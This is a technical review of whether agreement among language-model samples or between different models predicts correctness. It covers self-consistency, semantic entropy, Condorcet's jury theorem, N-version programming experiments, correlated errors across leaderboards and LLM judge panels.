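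Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a single sample has a 30 percent chance of being right and a 40 percent chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over very many samples is almost never right.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose a great deal. Both models are small and have no separate reasoning mode.

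### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or letters. For answers in free text, one has to decide which of them mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong together.
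3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p·ln p, over all groups.

The standard version estimates p from the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. A simpler version, which works about equally well, uses the share of answers in each group. For the ten answers above, this gives

−(0.6·ln 0.6 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.1·ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning give 0.

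| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Winner of the vote | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | Canberra (right) | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6 Sydney, 4 Canberra | Sydney (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 10 Canberra | Canberra (right) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | Sydney (wrong) | 1 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues evaluated the method with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached 0.790, while entropy computed from the exact wording reached 0.691. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, as in the last row of the table.

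Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied that remaining class in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The lower score follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy. More surprisingly, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, while other errors became much rarer. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of a model's errors.

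### How well agreement predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this kind. It uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

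Ding computed the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right. It was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. In terms of AUROC, 0.20 corresponds to at most about 0.62 and 0.59 to at most about 0.87. The correlation was generally higher on AIME, where wrong answers have more room to scatter. On GPQA, the results were:

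| Model | Correlation | Majority answer wrong | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.35 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 0.38 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but their consistency was weak evidence that they were correct. Its majority answer was wrong 52 percent of the time overall and 48 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of its samples agreed. Chance variation between samples doesn't explain these errors, because on 28 percent of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts.

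### Changing the order of the options

In a multiple-choice test, a model may repeat a letter because it favours that position. Ding checked this on 48 questions by shuffling the options twice and sampling 50 answers for each order. This is a metamorphic test, since the order of the options should not affect which one is right. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same option in every order on 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56 percent. Both avoided the letter D, whatever option it stood for.

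Accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent for mini and from 46 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1. A fixed preference for certain letters cannot by itself explain the fall, because A, B, C and D were each correct equally often in the original order. With 48 questions, part of the fall may be chance. The instability is clearer evidence than the fall in accuracy that high agreement on a letter can depend on the layout of the question.

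### A small check across providers

Ding also asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7 reached at least 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, 20 percent of answers with that much agreement were wrong, and its correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus. As with GPT-4.1, the most consistent model's agreement was not the most informative.

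On the 46 questions that GPT-4.1 had also answered, Ding counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same option.

| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. All four models were wrong on six questions, and on one of them they all chose D although the answer key gives B. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on open-ended questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only three wrong options.

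### Limits of the measurements

The participants used different prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. The 48 percent figure therefore describes one older model on one hard benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 56 percent. Ding did not specify the comparisons in advance, and the main study includes no models trained to reason at length before answering.

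*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, on five benchmarks with eight samples per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model, the probability rose from 38 to 51 percent on mathematics problems and from 65 to 77 percent on GPQA. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made errors in both modes.

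But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. Self-consistency remained informative, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning on, slightly lower than with it off. Agreement can therefore be a good way to rank a reasoning model's answers, even though its remaining errors are more likely to repeat.

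### What consistency is useful for

Contradictions are most useful for finding errors. A developer can generate pairs of questions, keep those whose answers conflict and pass them to a person. If the rule for identifying conflicts is exact, none of these pairs will be false alarms.

Agreement can also save computation. In a simulation on the existing samples, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had reached a consensus. This reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the vote's error rate. Such a rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, so it works even when that result is wrong. Using low agreement to decide which questions to send to a stronger model worked less well. In Ding's simulation, sending those questions to GPT-4.1 gave an accuracy of at most 36 percent, while using mini for everything gave 40 percent.

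A system can also decline to answer when its samples disagree. If GPT-4.1 mini with the step-by-step prompt had answered only when at least 80 percent of its samples agreed, it would have answered 59 percent of the time and lowered its error rate from 42 to 28 percent. With the same rule, GPT-4.1 would have answered 77 percent of the time and lowered its error rate only from 52 to 48 percent. A developer can't tell from the threshold alone how much it helps, and has to label a random sample of the answers that pass it. The bounds for random tests then apply to those answers.

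## Why agreement between models can count as evidence

A model that makes the same mistake every time passes any test of repeated sampling. A different model may not share the mistake, so its agreement looks like better evidence. The argument for trusting an answer that two models share has three premises:

1. Each model is right more often than a guesser.
2. Their errors are conditionally independent: given the true answer, one model's error tells nothing about the other's.
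3. Wrong answers scatter over several options, so two models that are both wrong seldom match.

If all three hold, a shared answer is probably right.

### Two models and four options

Suppose that two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If the wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, two wrong models match a third of the time, or on 1.3 percent of all questions. The probability that a shared answer is right is therefore

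0.64 / (0.64 + 0.0133) ≈ 98 percent.

Now suppose that both models are wrong on 12 percent of questions, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each is still 80 percent accurate, so each is wrong alone on 8 percent, and both are right on the remaining 72 percent. They share a wrong answer on 0.12 × 0.6 = 7.2 percent of questions, and a shared answer is right with probability 0.72 / 0.792, or 91 percent. Both changes contribute to the drop:

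| Both wrong | Same option when both wrong | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | one third | 98.0% |
| 4% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 12% | one third | 94.7% |
| 12% | 60% | 90.9% |
| 20% | always | 80.0% |

In the last row the two models always give the same answer, so asking the second one adds nothing.

When a question has many possible answers, agreement can be strong evidence even between weak models. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and errors are independent and evenly scattered, two models that are each right only 30 percent of the time are right on 99.5 percent of the questions where they agree. This result depends heavily on errors being evenly scattered, because a common slip in a calculation can lead many solvers to the same wrong number. The models' own accuracy matters too. With four options and the same assumptions about errors, two models that guess are right on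 only 25 percent of the questions where they agree, and two that are each right 20 percent of the time are right on only 16 percent, which is worse than either does alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a version of this argument for large groups in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its parts: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each of n voters is right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

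Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n.

| Voters | p = 80% | p = 60% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group whose members choose independently between two options, each with probability p of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one if p is above one half and zero if p is below it. With only two options, all members who are wrong give the same answer, so the theorem can rely only on the members' competence and independence.

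In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the assumptions of voter competence and independence are in tension. Voters often become competent by studying the same evidence, for example, and if that evidence is misleading, they all go wrong together. They accept that larger groups are more reliable, but argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) had already proved a theorem with weaker premises, under which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. Developers who let several language models vote on an answer face the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters.

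### How often two models accept the same false claim

When models judge claims as true or false, the dangerous event is false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁·E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so the rate of false agreement is the average of this product. By the definition of covariance,

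average of E₁·E₂ = p₁p₂ + covariance of E₁ and E₂.

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). This gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both models have to make the error. Nor can it fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or below zero. For error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the possibilities are:

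| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (minimum) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | 0% |

For the same two accuracies, independence and the worst case thus differ by a factor of ten. The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the weaker model makes errors that the better one does not.

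A lower correlation does not always mean less false agreement. Suppose a developer uses a second model to check one that accepts 5 percent of false claims. A checker with an error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 2.5 percent of false claims unflagged. A checker with a correlation of only 0.15 but an error rate of 30 percent leaves 3 percent unflagged.

The formula covers only false claims, so the reliability of an accepted claim also depends on what share of all claims are false. Suppose the two models agree in accepting 2.5 percent of false claims and 85 percent of true ones. If half of all claims are false, about 3 percent of the claims that both accept are false. If 95 percent are false, as they might be in a search for rare discoveries, more than a third of the claims that both accept are false.

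### Several copies of one newspaper

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The copies would agree even if the story were false. In the formula, ρ is 1 and both error rates equal the paper's error rate p, so the probability of false agreement is also p, however many copies the reader buys.

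The value of agreement between two sources depends on how each arrived at its answer, and whether it could have reached a different one if that answer were wrong. A second newspaper would add evidence if it sent its own reporter, but it would add little if both papers printed the same news agency's report. Similarly, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported the same ten false proofs because both relied on the same faulty library.

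People who work separately can still make the same mistake, as when two reporters rely on the same mistaken witness. Whether separate work leads to separate errors is an empirical question, and software engineers have tested it on a large scale.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same specification without consulting one another. A computer runs every version on each input, and a voting program returns the majority's output. Engineers were using this method in safety-critical systems by the 1980s. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing programs without ground truth, by running two versions on a very large number of inputs and counting every output on which they agreed as correct.

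Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that two earlier experiments had judged outputs this way and so could have missed any error that both versions shared. They designed their own to test independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 yes-or-no results.

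The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if the program crashed or if any of its 241 results differed.

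The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1 percent. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence predicts fewer than one, and eight failed together on two inputs.

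About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task prescribed. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the second failed only on inputs where the first also failed. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Because every result is a yes or a no, two programs that get the same result wrong give the same answer.

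### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the engineers who had proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programs an inadequately tested class project and conjectured that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages. They removed 82 faults before accepting those programs, and only one pair was identical.

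Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares only the programs' outputs. In their own experiment, quite different faults had made programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the critics' papers, and no failure rates for the six programs. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ.

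Their best reply was a further experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The results were again inconsistent with independent errors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a casual development process caused the original result. However, all these experiments used students and small programs, so they do not establish how strongly errors correlate in industrial software.

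### The experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
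|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

(All failures are per million inputs. The last row, and the 126 above it, follow from the published failure rates.)

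One mistake in geometry accounts for most of the shared failures by the agents. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1 and the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Every program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 2. Changing the programming language did not help. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and many pairs written in different languages, or by different tools, failed on exactly the same inputs.

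Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures in both experiments, by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and three for the agents'. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn against reading too much into such averages, since some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. For anyone who relies on agreement, it matters more that both experiments found far more majority failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

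### Why separate work does not give independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on input x. It measures how difficult x is. If two programmers work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

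average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently. The variance adds to that rate unless every input is equally difficult. Suppose that no program fails on 99 percent of inputs and half of all programs fail on each input in the other 1 percent. A single program then fails 0.5 percent of the time, and two programs fail together 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25 percent, of the time. If their failures were independent, the joint rate would be only 0.0025 percent, which is 100 times lower. One program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

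The result undermines the second premise of the argument from agreement. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, errors are independent given the input, but the premise requires them to be independent given only the true answer. Two questions can both have the answer B even though one is easy and the other misleads most people. So two models' errors will usually be correlated even if they share no training data, designers or code.

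Difficult questions also limit how much adding models to a vote can help. Suppose models answer yes-or-no questions and are right 80 percent of the time on average. Each model is right with probability 0.9 on four fifths of the questions, and with probability 0.4 on the rest, which are misleading.

| Models voting | Majority right if errors were independent | Majority right with misleading questions |
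|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80.4% |

Beyond five models, accuracy falls, because a larger group is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which seven versions of a program are better than any other number. They also prove that voting reduces the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of all programs fail. Even then, the gain can be much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. In another of their examples, a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs on average, and the aim is to fail on fewer than one in a billion. That would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others.

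### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all programmers draw on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both fail becomes

average of θ_A·θ_B = (average of θ_A)·(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

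A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose inputs come in two equally common kinds. Programs produced by method A fail on 20 percent of the first kind and never on the second, while programs produced by method B do the reverse. Each program fails on 10 percent of all inputs, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent of inputs.

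Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They conclude, more practically, that combining two equally reliable methods that tend to fail on different inputs is better than using one of them twice. A method that differs more but is much less reliable can still make the pair worse, as with the checker with a 30 percent error rate.

Engineers therefore have to measure how often two systems fail together, which becomes harder as the systems become more reliable. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail together on one input in ten billion. Confirming that rate by the zero-failure bound would take about 30 billion tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify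 assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. When only one answer can be right, disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong, even if the models' errors are correlated. A contradiction within one model proves an error in the same way. Differential testing uses disagreement to find faults by running several programs on the same inputs and examining the cases where their outputs differ. Correlated errors only reduce the number of faults the method finds.

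Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana applied this to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their program starts with an unlabelled input that several networks put in the same class. It then uses gradients to change the input step by step, lowering one network's score for that class while keeping the others' scores high. It makes only changes that should not affect the right answer, such as different lighting or a small dark patch. The researchers tested 15 networks on five data sets and found thousands of disagreements. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer towards the guardrail. The method cannot find an input on which all the networks make the same mistake.

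DeepXplore also tries to activate units that no earlier test has activated. It introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test, to measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the network. Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

A test can reach high neuron coverage without checking much. In the tent network h, the input x = 2 switches on all three units. The faulty network ReLU(x+1) − 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x−1) has the same units and also returns 0 at x = 2, so it passes this test with full coverage, but at x = 1 it returns −1 instead of 0. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied neuron coverage on image classifiers and driving networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* When they changed the test generator to favour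 higher coverage, it found fewer defects and produced less natural pictures, and the errors were concentrated in fewer classes.

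## How often language models share errors

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often hundreds of language models are wrong on the same questions, and how often they then give the same answer. They have found many more shared errors than they would expect if the models erred independently. Some of those apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key.

### The same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers behind two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common test. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

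| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, mostly ten options | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, four options | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by choosing at random. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but such a close match suggests a common origin.

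Random choice is a low baseline, because test writers deliberately include wrong options that match common mistakes. Models may therefore choose the same wrong option without having learned the same falsehood. Ding's small check across providers used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's bias towards certain answer letters, and it still found more shared errors than that baseline predicted.

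### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to see which properties of a pair are associated with a higher match rate. Each row below gives the change in that rate, in percentage points, with the other properties held constant.

| Property of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 | no data |
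| Both models more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.6 |

(The last row is the sum of three of the published coefficients.) On Helm, the models' accuracy matters far more to how often they share errors than whether they have the same developer. Someone who consults a second strong model from another company should still expect it to share many of the first one's errors.

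Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree, c, with how often they would agree if their errors were independent and evenly spread, e:

similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e).

In the earlier example, two models are each 80 percent accurate, are both wrong on 12 percent of questions, and choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of those questions. They agree on 79.2 percent of all questions, and independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 65.3 percent, so their similarity is (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

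Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Their data come from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are less independent than they look.

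### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty answer keys can produce the same trend. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the test marks both wrong and they appear to share an error.

| True accuracy of each model | Both marked wrong | Same option when both marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.8% | 36% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 3.1% | 89% |

The match rate rises steeply even though the models' real errors stay independent. As models improve, they share fewer real errors, but the wrong labels remain. This effect probably contributes to the trends above, but it can't account for all of the matching. For two models that are each right 70 percent of the time, the match rate would be only 43 percent even if 5 percent of the labels were wrong, well below the Helm average of 60 percent.

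Audits confirm that wrong labels account for a large share of strong models' apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42 to 48 percent of the errors made by each of the five most accurate image classifiers it examined were on images that reviewers or AI judges had flagged as mislabelled. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, experts reviewed 152 cases from three sets of published exercises in which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 cases and the model in four. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6·P/18.

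Experts writing new problems make such mistakes too. When Chandra and colleagues graded GPT-6-Astra on their 50 physics problems, they at first counted several failures. They consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, which left only one failure. If a second model had given the same answers, grading with the original solutions would have counted them as shared errors.

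Some auditors use agreement between models to look for possible errors in answer keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did this with three models that answer questions about pictures. On 134 of 1,500 questions, all the readable answers matched each other but differed from the key. The paper calls these questions only candidates for correction, because when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent after the researchers shuffled the questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports the results of checking three suspicious questions from the science test GPQA by hand. One was labeled with the wrong answer, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

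Better statistics can narrow the search for bad labels. In Land's audit, 81 percent of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 percent of the others. One model agreed with 78 percent of the wrong labels the audit detected, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. That model may have seen the labels in training. If so, it shares the answer key's errors, and the test counts them as correct.

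### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, so shared errors also affect evaluation. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. When the judge and a weaker model make the same mistake, the judge marks it correct, so weaker models get scores that are too high. Models stronger than the judge get scores that are too low, because the judge rejects correct answers that differ from its own.

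Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41 percent). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore doesn't remove the bias if the judge is similar to the model it grades.

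Similarity may also limit what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors. These results are correlations from small models. Showing that similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar while keeping its accuracy the same, which nobody has yet done.

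### Effective votes

A panel of language models acting as judges might reduce the effect of any one member's bias. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

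To express how much the judges repeat one another, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. Let each judge's error be 1 or 0, with variance v, and let φ be the average error correlation between two judges. The average error of k judges then has variance

v·(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

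The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 290 of those labels (90.9 percent) were right. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong label, but these judges did so on 29 pairs. Unanimity was still informative, since when at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time.

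Kohli repeated the measurement on three other tasks. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, the model chooses which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench it chooses the better of two chatbot responses.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
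| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

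### Contested questions

Many of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. All nine judges differed from the most common human label on 51 pairs, 36 of which came from that third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose that label, so it is a weak standard of truth.

Ambiguity explains part of the result, but the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The number was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed labels that do not depend on a vote among annotators. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though RewardBench's labels may also contain errors.

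It is less clear how much of the correlation comes from hard questions and how much from similar models. Kohli attributes only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagree, and a sentence that is easy for people can be hard for every language model. Ten simulated annotators, whose answers were drawn at random from the human answers to each pair, provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes depending on the task. Their answers to any given pair are independent, so hard questions alone removed about half of their votes, compared with about three quarters lost by the models.

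### Questions that every model gets wrong

Effective votes describe pairs of models, and pairs do not determine how a whole group behaves. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies the co-failure rate β, the share of questions on which every model in a group is wrong. Many systems combine models by returning one member's answer. A vote does this, and so does a router, a program that decides which model should handle each question. If every member is wrong, whichever answer the system returns is wrong too, so

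accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

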